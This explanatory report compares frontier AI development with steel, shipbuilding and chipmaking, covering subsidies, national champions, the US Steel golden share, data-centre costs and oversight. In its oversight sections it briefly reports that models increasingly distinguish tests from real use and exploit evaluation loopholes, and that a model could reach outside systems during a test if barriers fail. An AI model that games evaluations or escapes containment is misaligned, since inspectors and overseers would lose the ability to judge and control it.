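# Frontier AI as a Strategic Heavy Industry: What Subsidies, National Champions and State Ownership Mean for Safety

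## What does it mean to treat frontier AI as a strategic heavy industry?

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. Frontier developers are the organisations that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training a frontier model now takes buildings, electricity and machinery on a scale that recalls steelworks and shipyards. Governments have begun to treat the developers much as they have long treated steelmakers, by subsidising them, protecting them from foreign rivals, buying from them and sometimes asking for an ownership stake. In the phrase "strategic heavy industry", "heavy" refers to the size and timing of production costs, and "strategic" to a state's belief that it must not lose the industry. An industry can be one without the other. Cement is heavy but seldom strategic, while a small firm that writes military encryption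 software may be strategic and own little more than laptops.

### What a developer makes, and with what

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. A model can drop off the frontier without changing, because newer ones overtake it.

Modern models are neural networks, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides development into stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of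 thousands of specialised chips, which gives the model broad knowledge. Post-training refines the model with curated examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers then combine the model with other software, such as web search and filters for harmful content, release it and keep updating it. According to the report, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of that pays for compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Running them now takes more compute because newer models work through long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer.

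Training a frontier model produces a file containing the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run or alter the model. Many frontier developers keep the weights on guarded servers and sell access, while others publish them for download, which makes the model "open-weight". Unlike a steelworks, weights can be stolen by copying them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) contrasts weights with nuclear capability, noting that they can spread around the world within hours.

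Developers sit at the end of a chain of suppliers. Nvidia designs many of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft buy chips in bulk, house them in data centres and rent out computing time. Some developers rent and others train on their own machines. Google designs chips, runs a cloud business and trains frontier models. Developers and cloud providers depend on each other, because a developer cannot train without chips and a cloud provider with a new data centre needs a tenant big enough to fill it. Few firms operate at each stage of the chain. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) describes the infrastructure as monopolised "up and down the stack", above all in cloud computing, data centres and chips. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only the four or five biggest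 technology companies, and developers in compute partnerships with them, could work at the frontier in 2024. A government that wants to help or restrain a developer can therefore act on chip designers, chip manufacturers and cloud providers as well as on the developer itself.

### Why "heavy", and why "strategic"

Heavy industries depend on capital that is large, long-lived and lumpy, meaning that capacity can only be added in big pieces. Suppose a steel mill costs $1 billion to build and will roll 10 million tonnes over its life. Ignoring interest, its owner has to earn $100 a tonne above running costs to recover the investment. Once the mill is built, though, the $1 billion is already spent, so the owner does better to keep producing at any price above running costs than to close. In general, if a plant costs *F* to build, produces *q* units over its life and costs *c* per unit to run,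 its owner will build it only if they expect a price of at least *F*/*q* + *c*, but will keep producing at any price above *c*.

Much of the trouble in heavy industry comes from that gap. Overcapacity lasts because producers can operate for years at prices that never repay the investment, and because a bankruptcy may give a plant a new owner without closing it. High fixed costs also favour large producers, so these industries tend to have few firms.

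A data centre and its grid connection fit this description well. A training run also fits in some respects, because the developer pays for all of it before earning anything from customers, and can then serve each extra customer for little more than the cost of running the chips. The chips themselves fit less well, because newer designs outclass them within a few years.

An industry becomes strategic when a state judges it too important to security or growth to lose or to leave to foreign suppliers. Arithmetic can't settle that judgement, but governments have real grounds for making it about frontier AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats frontier AI as a national strategic asset because governments with developers on their soil can withdraw access from others, and countries without developers depend on what those governments allow. AI companies also gain financially from the label. *Mutually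 Assured Deregulation* (2025) records how they have presented themselves as essential to national security, and quotes OpenAI's submission that regulation by individual US states could "undermine [U.S.] national security". A developer that makes this argument may be right, but it is also asking for lighter rules.

### The tools of industrial policy

Industrial policy is government action to build up a chosen industry. Subsidies are its simplest form, and they differ in which cost they lower. A production subsidy lowers the running cost *c*, for instance with cheap electricity, and encourages a firm to produce more with its existing plant. An investment subsidy lowers *F* for firms already in the business, through cheap loans or tax credits on new machinery, so they add capacity. An entry subsidy, such as free land, makes it cheaper to start a firm, so more firms enter. In AI, the equivalents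 would be cheap power for a working data centre, a tax credit for building another, and free computing time for a start-up about to train its first large model.

State purchasing supports producers by adding demand, and a producer can borrow against a ministry's promise to buy. Trade protection, through tariffs or bans on foreign goods, shifts much of the cost from the treasury to domestic customers, who pay higher prices. The AI Now Institute also counts competition policy as a tool, since a government can shape the industry by permitting or blocking a merger without spending anything.

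Other tools give the state ownership of a company or control over it. With an equity stake, the state owns some of the shares, usually with proportional voting rights and a proportional share of the profits. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the US government owns stakes, and sees these stakes as attempts to gain control, unlike earlier bailouts, which were rescues. A golden share gives a government a veto over certain company decisions, regardless of the size of its financial stake. Nationalization transfers a company or its assets into state ownership, while soft nationalization is the growth of state control over companies that remain privately owned.

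A national champion is a company that a government favours so that it can compete with foreign rivals. The government can use any of these tools to support it, and the company can be privately owned. In November 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026) reported an American plan to give more than two dozen companies that title and help them sell abroad.

### The golden share in US Steel

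US Steel shows how much control a government can gain over a company without buying it. Japan's Nippon Steel offered nearly $15 billion for US Steel in December 2023. American law lets the president block or attach conditions to a foreign purchase that threatens national security. President Biden blocked this one in January 2025, but President Trump ordered a new review in April and approved the purchase in June, on conditions that included a golden share for the government. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that courts cannot review a president's finding that a purchase threatens national security. In foreign takeovers, the president therefore largely decides which industries are strategic.

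Fortune's *Nippon Steel's takeover of U.S. Steel is done* (2025) gives the companies' own list of the matters that need government consent:

- reducing the investment that Nippon Steel promised, which comes to $11 billion through 2028
- changing US Steel's name or headquarters
- closing or idling its plants
- moving production or jobs out of the United States
- buying competing businesses in the United States
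- certain decisions on trade, labour and sourcing outside the United States

American Machinist's *Nippon Steel Completes US Steel Takeover* uses slightly narrower wording on plants, covering only "certain decisions" on closing or idling existing American plants. According to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'*, the company's charter also forbids moving the legal domicile abroad without consent and voids any act that lacks the required consent. The full national security agreement remains unpublished.

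The share carries no economic interest, but it does carry the right to appoint one director. In his November 2025 *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) stated that he held the share, named a Commerce Department official to use its powers and put a lawyer from the same department on the board. Under later presidents, the powers pass to federal agencies. Nippon Steel had wanted them to lapse after perhaps three or four years, but The Spokesman-Review reported that American officials insisted that they be permanent.

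The administration used the veto within months. US Steel announced in September 2025 that it would close its steelworks in Granite City, Illinois, where eight hundred people worked. The government blocked the closure, and the company complied. But the veto does not stop US Steel from moving work to non-union plants inside the country, which had been a main fear of the steelworkers' union (Portside, *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal*, 2026).

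An ordinary regulation tells every firm in advance what it may not do, while a golden share binds one firm and lets the government decide each question as it comes up. The *Harvard Law Review* comment welcomes this flexibility, arguing that the company can make its case each time and the government can respond to changing conditions. But it also means that the effect of a golden share depends heavily on who holds it. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor whom Portside quotes, thought the share would give workers real leverage under a consistently pro-union president and called it "a wild card" under one without that commitment.

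### Who owns, how many, who pays

Industrial structure covers who owns the producers, how many there are and who finances them. Each of these can change without the others, though arguments about AI policy often treat them as a single choice between the market and the state. Suppose five privately owned developers are funded by private investors. If the state starts paying half their data-centre bills, only the source of finance changes. If two of them merge using their own money, only the number of developers changes. If the state buys all five but lets them keep competing and raising money from private lenders, only the ownership changes.

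Governments often finance an industry without owning it. Critics at the AI Now Institute call one version of this the "de-risking state", in which the government bears most of the real risk in a new market but doesn't own the private companies that profit from it.

Actual proposals tend to make several changes at once. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sketches a public-private project, led by the United States with its allies, that would have priority access to the most advanced chips and could eventually absorb the private developers. The number of frontier projects would fall from perhaps four to perhaps one, and their ownership and financing would change too. If the result were safer or more dangerous, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible.

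The US government can forbid US Steel from closing a plant, even though Nippon Steel owns the company and pays for the investment. So "who owns it?" has to cover both who holds the shares and who controls the decisions. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that governments generally end up controlling the strategic uses of a technology without owning the underlying science. Its example is telecommunications, which private companies built. Governments later regulated the industry and then required companies to give them access for national security. If that is right, a state could come to steer frontier developers closely while all their shares stayed in private hands.

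### Safety and oversight

Safety means avoiding serious harm from a model's misuse or unintended behaviour. Misuse includes a criminal getting a model's help with a cyberattack or a novice getting its help with a biological weapon. Unintended behaviour ranges from simple errors to a system acting outside its operators' control. Bengio and colleagues add systemic risks, such as lost jobs and weakened human autonomy. These can arise even when models work as intended and are used honestly, and they call for different remedies. Safety is also distinct from security of supply, which the US Steel agreement protects. Loyal domestic companies could supply all the frontier models a country wants, and every one of those models could still be unsafe.

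Oversight is the ability of an outside body to see what a developer does, judge it, and stop it if necessary. Seeing what a developer does requires access to its models, training plans and incident records. Many governments lack even the incident records. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

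Judging whether a model is safe takes expertise and some independence from the developer, as well as access to the model. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so even an inspector with full access may see a dangerous model pass its tests.

Stopping an AI system requires legal authority and a practical means. For the gravest risks, the World Internet Conference recommends keeping options for human takeover, reduced functionality, rollback to an earlier version and shutdown. The government's share in US Steel would help little with any of these. It comes with a director on the board, who can see much of what the company does, but the disclosed vetoes protect production, and the government first used them to keep a plant open. If a frontier developer's charter copied the clause on closures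 word for word, a president could forbid the company to idle a data centre but could not use the clause to order one idled. AI regulators also face a deadline that steel regulators never did, because once a developer has published a model's weights, an order to withdraw the model would not remove the copies already on other people's machines.

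## How closely does frontier AI resemble steel, shipbuilding and semiconductors?

People who call frontier AI a heavy industry are usually comparing it to steel, shipbuilding or semiconductors. It resembles all three most closely in its high fixed costs. The semiconductor comparison needs care because chipmakers also supply AI developers, so a claim that the two industries are alike may mean only that AI developers buy many chips.

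### Why large fixed costs leave few producers

The formula for the steel mill's break-even price, *F*/*q* + *c*, also gives any producer's average cost. The first term is the fixed cost spread over output, and the second is the running cost of each unit. Higher output shrinks only the first term, so among similar producers the one with the most customers has the lowest average cost.

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion to create a model, and each hour of the model's work then costs $2 in chips and electricity. Before the model goes out of date, customers will buy 4 billion hours and pay up to $12 for each. A single developer serving all of them has an average cost of $4.50 an hour. If two developers each spend $10 billion and split the customers, the average cost is $7. With four developers it is $12, and with eight it is $22, which nobody will pay. If *n* developers each spend *F* on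 a model and *c* on each hour of its work, and they split a total demand of *Q* hours equally, each has an average cost of *nF*/*Q* + *c*. At a price of *p*, at most *Q*(*p* − *c*)/*F* developers can cover their costs. The limit in this example is four developers, and it falls to two if the next generation of models costs $20 billion and demand stays the same.

In the same example, price competition leads producers to sell below full cost. Four developers each sell a billion hours at $12 and break even. One then cuts its price to $9 and doubles its sales, so it takes in $18 billion, spends $14 billion and makes $4 billion. When the other three match the price, each developer sells a billion hours again, but at $9 against a full cost of $12, and loses $3 billion. None gains by leaving, because every hour sold still brings in $7 more than it costs to provide. Each also has a reason to undercut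 the others again as long as the price is above $2. Real developers have some protection from this, since their models differ and customers don't all switch at once.

A steelmaker pays most of *F* once and can then run the mill for decades. A developer has to pay *F* again for the next model, often within a year. If it expects to lose money on that model, it will build it only if investors or a government cover the loss. A glut of frontier models therefore lasts only as long as someone keeps funding new ones, whereas a steel glut can last for decades without new money.

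The price war is a tendency, and at least one developer has so far escaped it. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.286 billion and compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, puts its cash flow for those six months at positive $3.9 billion.

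High fixed costs help oversight by keeping the number of developers small enough for a regulator to know each one. But they also put every developer under pressure to sell early, and safety testing adds to *F* and delays sales.

### What training costs, and what the build-out costs

No developer publishes its *F*, but outsiders can estimate parts of it. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses data from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, to track the record cost of a training run. That cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023 and is now hundreds of millions of dollars.

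That figure covers only the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including only about $500 million on the final runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed spending $141 million and $216 million on research compute over roughly a year each, with final runs accounting for about 23% and 12% respectively. All three companies therefore spent several times as much on developing models as on the final runs.

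A rival that waits to learn which experiments worked can skip many of them. Suppose a follower in the example above could build a similar model for $3 billion. If each company sold a billion hours, the follower would break even at $5 an hour and the leader at $12. Denain and Wu checked whether followers spend a larger share on final training runs, as they would if they skipped experiments. MiniMax does spend a larger share than OpenAI, but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to support a conclusion.

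Part of *F* is also wages, and researchers, unlike a blast furnace, can leave for a competitor. In an older study, Epoch AI attributed 47–67% of the cost of developing a model to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and only 2–6% to energy.

Total compute budgets are much larger than these sums because they also cover serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

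Most of the construction happens on other companies' balance sheets. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up the capital spending that five American companies plan for 2026 and arrives at as much as $828 billion:

- Amazon, $220 billion
- Alphabet, Google's parent company, up to $205 billion
- Microsoft, about $170 billion
- Meta, up to $145 billion
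- SpaceX, which includes the developer xAI, up to $88 billion

The first four account for up to $740 billion of this. The four biggest companies of this kind spent just over $200 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2026).

Companies have also signed contracts for later years. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Bloomberg count of these commitments for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Future leases make up $1.3 trillion of the total and other orders $1.9 trillion. Some leases run for 30 years, and some of the money is for things other than data centres. The $3 trillion and the $828 billion overlap in ways that nobody outside the companies can work out, so adding them would be a mistake.

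These sums are huge, but earlier build-outs took a larger share of the economy. According to an essay in City Journal, a magazine published by a free-market think tank, American railway investment at its peak took nearly three times the share of national income that AI did when the essay was written. Spending on the electricity system around 1920 also took about three times AI's share.

Spending on this scale shows up in company accounts, loans and leases, which makes the industry easier to track. It also makes governments reluctant to halt AI development. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter of 2026, and several are turning to borrowed money. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, expects trouble at these companies to spread to the rest of the market. A regulator would have to weigh that risk before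 ordering a long halt to frontier training.

### Plant: size, speed and working life

A new steel mill costs a few billion dollars and an advanced chip plant around $20 billion. Epoch AI puts the cost of building a typical data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment at $38 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecasts that Microsoft's Fairwater site will cost more than $100 billion. Measured by the cost of a single site, AI is a heavier industry than the ones it resembles. This scale helps oversight because few organisations can build such sites, and those that do need permits, lenders and contractors.

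Data centres can be built faster than chip plants. The sites in Epoch AI's database take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power, and xAI projected 12 months for its Colossus 2. TSMC broke ground on its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2021, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) dates the start of the company's American operations to 2025. Long construction gives regulators time to hire inspectors and write rules before a plant opens, but a 12-month build is shorter than many legislative processes.

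Asset life differs even more. Blast furnaces and dry docks work for decades, and a chip plant that has fallen behind can spend many years making simpler chips for cars. According to an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, data-centre buildings and power systems also last, but the chips inside can become uncompetitive within a few years while still working perfectly. Epoch AI calculates that recovering the cost of a building with interest takes about 13 cents a year per dollar spent, compared with 24 cents for servers. Under its standard assumptions, a one-gigawatt centre costs about $8.5 billion a year in total, but this would rise to about $13 billion if the equipment lasted only three years and fall to about $7 billion if it lasted seven.

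Running the data centre accounts for only $0.9 billion of that annual cost. Once it is built, the owner therefore does better to rent it out for $2 billion a year than to close it, even though recovering the investment would take more than four times as much. The gap between running cost and full cost is wider than in steel, where ore, coal and power make up most of the cost of a tonne. Data centres could therefore fall into a worse price war than steel mills do. It would probably end sooner, because newer chips do the same work with less electricity and eventually push the price below what old ones cost to run.

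Because AI chips have a short useful life, a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying new ones, and a government that controls their sale can attach conditions each time. Steel regulators have no such leverage over a mill that is already running. But chips get cheaper as they age, and old ones may be bought by people no regulator is monitoring.

### Power and visibility

A large electric steel furnace draws roughly 100 megawatts. One gigawatt, ten times as much, is the output of a large nuclear plant, and Quartz (2026) reported that five AI data centres of at least that size were due to open in 2026. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of all AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, comparable to New York State at peak demand. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts would equal about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half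 of France's and 90% of Britain's. Even so, at the prices and usage in Epoch AI's cost model, electricity for a one-gigawatt centre costs about $0.6 billion a year, well under a tenth of the centre's total cost. The main constraint is getting a grid connection, which usually requires a utility's agreement and often a public authority's. This gives governments a say before any chips arrive.

The chips also turn nearly all that power into heat, which makes the sites hard to hide. Epoch AI measures the cooling equipment in satellite images and estimates each site's power from it. According to its notes on method, true cooling capacity could be twice the estimate or half of it, depending on fan speed. But the estimates were almost exact in the two cases where the researchers knew the real figure.

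An outside body can therefore count large data centres much as it counts shipyards. But anyone can see what kind of ship a yard is building, whereas a data centre training a dangerous model looks the same from above as one running video recommendations. The 13 American sites that Epoch AI first tracked also held only about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide by late 2025.

### Learning by doing, and military use

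In shipyards and aircraft factories, each doubling of total past output has tended to cut the labour needed per unit by a roughly constant fraction. If the fraction is 20%, the eighth ship takes about half the labour of the first. American yards built some 2,700 Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. The first took about eight months, and by 1943 the average was around six weeks. Better equipment accounts for some of the drop, and so does haste. Many of the welded hulls cracked, and a few broke in two. Similarly, the share of working chips on each silicon wafer rises as chipmakers gain practice.

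AI developers learn too, mostly from the experiments that use the bulk of their research compute, but their lessons spread to competitors faster. A shipyard's know-how stays largely with its workforce and its layout. Denain and Wu list several ways a lagging AI company can pick up what a leader has learned, from reading publications and hearing rumours to training on the output of the leader's model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for this purpose. An inspector can monitor most of an industry's capability by watching the leading producers if know-how stays with them, but some AI capability soon appears elsewhere. Methods for making models safer can spread just as easily.

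Governments protected steel and shipbuilding partly because armies and navies needed them. AI also has military value, but its military and civilian uses are much harder to separate. A destroyer is visibly different from a tanker, whereas the same model weights can find security flaws for a software company or for an attacker. The chemical industry was somewhat similar. The City Journal essay, which considers it the best analogy for AI, says American spending on chemicals rose from about 6% of national income to 9% during the First World War. Military importance gives a government a motive and legal powers to inspect developers, but also a reason to withhold its findings from independent researchers, foreign regulators and the public.

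### What changes when the product is a file

A stolen model can fit on a portable drive. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has about a trillion weights, according to Epoch AI, so at two bytes per weight it would take up about two terabytes. In the cost formula, a thief gets what the developer spent *F* on and from then on pays only *c*. Serving millions of people with a stolen model would still take a data centre, but a small group could run it on a few machines. No overseer would know about the people using a stolen model, and inspecting the original developer would not reveal them.

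A model also loses its lead within months. In Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many tests into one score, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On cyber tests, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a lag of six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, so even if access to a dangerous frontier capability is restricted, something similar may be available to download in less than a year. The short lead also discourages caution. A steelmaker that stops for three months loses three months of sales, but an AI developer can lose most of its advantage over free, downloadable models in that time.

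Better training methods can also substitute for physical plant. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and scores 126 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, just over a quarter as many, and scores 148. Some of that gain may come from imitating stronger models. Steel made a comparable leap when electric furnaces let small mills melt scrap, but that required building new furnaces. Such gains in AI are a problem for any rule that uses training compute to decide which models need inspection, because a threshold set at GPT-4's level would exempt Kimi K2.5, a far more capable model.

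Finally, a model can do harm before anyone buys it. A ship endangers its crew once it sails, and an inspector can examine it at the dock before then. A model that can operate a computer may reach systems outside the developer during a test if the test's barriers fail. Developers also use their models internally. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have its models build better models, with a warning that the company will lose to rivals if this fails. An inspection at the point of sale would come after both the testing and the internal use. Chemicals are again a closer match than steel, since a chemical plant can poison its neighbours before it sells anything.

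### Chips, data centres and models

Much of the disagreement over the comparison disappears once chips, data centres and models are considered separately. Chipmaking is itself a heavy industry, with nearly all the usual traits. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes, and a handful of firms supply the specialised memory that accounts for 63% of the chips' component costs. Data centres resemble heavy industry in their cost, size, power use and visibility, but less so in their working life. Models have the high fixed costs of heavy industry but few of its other traits.

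| Feature of heavy industry | Chips and data centres | Models | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| High fixed costs | Close fit | Close fit, but the cost recurs with each model | Mixed: few producers to watch, but pressure to sell early |
| Large plant | Close fit | Only through rented or owned data centres | Helps |
| Slow construction | Chip plants fit; data centres can take a year | Poor fit | Fast building hinders |
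| Long asset life | Buildings fit; AI chips last a few years | Poor fit: leads last months | Mixed for chips; hinders for models |
| Heavy energy use | Close fit | Only through data centres | Helps |
| Learning by doing | Close fit in chipmaking | Partial fit: lessons leak quickly | Leaks hinder |
| Military use | Close fit | Close fit, but inseparable from civilian use | Mixed: more powers, more secrecy |
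| Visible sites | Close fit | Poor fit | Helps to find sites, not to judge models |
| Product hard to copy | Close fit | Poor fit | Copying hinders |
| More output needs more plant | Close fit | Partial fit: better methods substitute | Hinders rules based on compute |
| Product inert until sale | Close fit | Poor fit | Hinders inspection at the point of sale |

The tools that governments developed for steel and ships, such as investment subsidies, tariffs and vetoes over plant closures, therefore apply well to the two lower layers, but the dangers particular to frontier AI come mostly from the top one. Controlling the lower layers gives a government some influence over the top, because nobody can train a frontier model without them, but that influence is hard to target. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, so a limit on chips or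 power would fall largely on other users unless someone, perhaps the cloud provider, could tell the customers apart. The Lowy Institute essay describes the boom as "digitally American but physically and industrially Asian". Because the layers are in different countries, a government that controls one may have to negotiate for another.

Contracts tie the layers together financially. Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion of compute commitments in Anthropic's filing, while Almazora's figure a month earlier was $518 billion, so the total depends on the date or on what counts as a commitment. Either sum is many times the company's annual revenue. A developer that has promised to pay for years of computing has taken on the fixed costs of a heavy industry without owning a plant. If a regulator orders it to pause training, it still owes rent on the idle machines, whereas a developer that rents by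 the hour can stop paying.

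## What did subsidized competition do to ships, steel and chips, and could governments restrain it?

Industries with large fixed costs have room for only a few producers, and a government can pay to have one of them in its own country. Subsidized competition occurs when several governments do this, each expanding its own producers at the expense of other countries'. This has happened in shipbuilding, steel and semiconductors, and governments have repeatedly tried to agree on limits.

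### How China bought the lead in shipbuilding

Around 2000, China built less than 10% of the world's ships. Its government named shipbuilding a strategic industry in the five-year plan for 2006–2010 and set output targets, which the yards met years early. By 2009 China was the world's largest shipbuilder. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) estimates what the policy cost and what it achieved.

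The three economists' main difficulty was that nobody had published figures for the subsidies, so they inferred them from how shipyards behaved. Trade agreements forbid many kinds of support, which gives governments a reason to hide it, and much of the help came as cheap steel, soft loans, coastal land below the market price and quick licences. The economists combined quarterly records of orders and deliveries from 1998 to early 2014, covering 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards, with annual Chinese data on each domestic yard's assets, location and owner.

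In their model, a yard keeps taking orders until the next ship would cost as much to build as it brings in, so price and tonnage together reveal the yard's costs. Suppose that before 2006 a yard takes orders for 100,000 tons at 12,000 yuan a ton, and that each additional 10,000 tons raises the cost of the next ton by 400 yuan. After 2006, with equipment, ship prices and steel prices unchanged, the yard takes orders for 150,000 tons. At its old costs, the last ton would have cost 14,000 yuan, a loss of 2,000 yuan. Since the yard took the order, something must have cut its costs by about that much. If *a* + *bq* is the cost of the next ton at pre-2006 costs when the yard builds *q* tons, and *P* is the price, the hidden subsidy per ton is *a* + *bq* − *P*. This leaves out the yards' power to raise prices, which was small. The actual estimate for 2006–2008 was 2,100 yuan per ton, adjusted for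 the complexity of the ship, or 14–18% of the average price. From 2009 it was 1,220 yuan.

The economists estimated subsidies for investment and entry in a similar way. Chinese yards kept expanding after ship prices collapsed in 2008, which makes sense if the state was covering 46% of the basic cost of new equipment, up from 27% before the crash. More than 30 new yards a year opened in China during the boom, compared with one or two a year in Japan and in South Korea. Subsidies must have covered between 51% and 64% of the cost of entry in the main shipbuilding provinces to explain that many new yards.

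If costs fell in 2006 for some other reason, the method wrongly counts the fall as a subsidy. Barwick and colleagues checked for this by leaving out the new yards, which might have had better technology, and by comparing Chinese yards with foreign ones. The estimates held up. Some of the support, such as faster licensing, cost the treasury little, so the total is better read as an estimate of what the policy was worth to the yards than of what the government spent.

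That total is 624 billion yuan, or about $91 billion, for 2006–2013. The industry's revenue over the same years was around 1,360 billion yuan. To compare the subsidies, the economists simulated the industry up to 2050 with each one alone, with all of them and with none.

| Subsidy | Estimated value, 2006–2013 (billion yuan) | Long-run profit gained per yuan of subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 431 | 0.32 if used alone |
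| Production | 156 | 0.50 if used alone |
| Investment | 37 | 0.74 if used alone |
| All three | 624 | 0.18 |

The combined policy thus had a gross return of 18%. It did worse than any of the three subsidies alone because entry subsidies drew in weak yards, which the other two then kept in business. Production and investment subsidies look much better when judged by revenue, since each yuan of either raised the industry's revenue by about 1.5 yuan. Local officials' promotions often depended on output, which may be why these subsidies were popular.

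The policy lifted China's share of the world market from 29% to 42%, while South Korea's fell from 48% to 39% and Japan's from 23% to 20%. About 70% of the extra Chinese output replaced ships that other countries would have built, and the rest added to the world total. Lower ship prices were worth 290 billion yuan to shipowners, but most of that gain went abroad because Chinese owners placed less than a tenth of the world's orders.

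China also ended up with idle shipyards. From 2006 to 2013, 143 yards entered the industry, while an estimated 64 would have entered without subsidies. The new yards were idle more often than the older ones, and during the 2009–2013 slump, output per unit of capital would have been 19% higher without state intervention. By 2020 the number of active yards had fallen by almost half from its peak.

In 2009 the government stopped approving new yards, and from 2013 it steered subsidies and bank loans to a "White List" of approved firms. Targeting was a better policy in principle. Barwick and colleagues estimate that production and investment subsidies would have returned 71% if confined to the 56 most profitable yards, compared with 37% if every yard received them. But only 31 of those yards were among the 56 firms they could identify on the government's list. State-owned firms made up 65% of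 the identified firms on the list, compared with 55% of the most profitable yards. They suggest that officials lacked information about the yards or that favoured interests had captured the process. A government choosing national champions in AI would face both problems, and would have to judge safety as well as efficiency.

Timing also mattered. The state handed out 90% of the money during the boom, when expansion was expensive and even weak yards could survive. With the same budget, subsidies paid in the slump would have returned 70%, compared with 38% in the boom.

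The policy had benefits that shipyard profits don't capture. A bigger world fleet cut the cost of shipping bulk goods by about 6%. By a rough calculation, this raised the volume of China's trade by $144 billion a year, though the gain to the country would be a fraction of that. Warship deliveries also rose several-fold at yards that build both naval and merchant vessels. The economists consider this evidence only suggestive because the military data are thin, but a government that wanted a navy might have thought the subsidies worthwhile.

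The most useful finding for AI is probably that entry subsidies more than doubled the number of new shipyards and drew in the least efficient ones. If free computing time had a similar effect on AI developers, a regulator would have more of them to inspect, and the additional ones would have the least money to spend on safety. Economists have separately modelled how subsidies affect the caution of existing AI developers.

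### Why steel plants stay open

Many shipyards closed once the boom ended, but the steel surplus has lasted for most of the past half-century and is growing. The most widely used figures come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, which measures excess capacity as the gap between what the world's mills could make and what buyers want. The OECD's *International efforts to address the steel crisis are intensifying* put the 2025 gap at 640 million tonnes. Its *Steel excess capacity continues to weigh on global markets*, published in June 2026, projected a gap of 745 million tonnes by 2028, which is 319 million more than all OECD countries now produce.

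By November the outlook had worsened. *Global steel excess capacity could exceed 700 million tonnes* (Silva, 2026) reports the Steel Committee's latest assessment, which put world capacity at 2.533 billion tonnes in the first half of 2026. Capacity was growing by 88 million tonnes a year, the fastest rate since 2013, while demand had fallen by 1.6% from a year earlier. On that trend, the excess would pass 700 million tonnes by the end of the year. Some of that excess is normal, since no mill runs at full capacity all the time. Mills used 76% of their capacity in 2025, and EUROMETAL's *OECD* (2026) gives a forecast of 74% or lower by 2028.

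A steel mill is worth keeping open as long as the price of steel is above its running cost. Some mills stay open even when the price is lower, because closing is expensive. Suppose a mill loses $10 million a year, and closing it would cost $300 million in severance pay and site cleanup. At 5% interest, that $300 million is equivalent to $15 million a year forever, so the owner loses less by keeping the mill open. Staying open also lets the owner benefit if the market recovers, without the expense of restarting a cold blast furnace.

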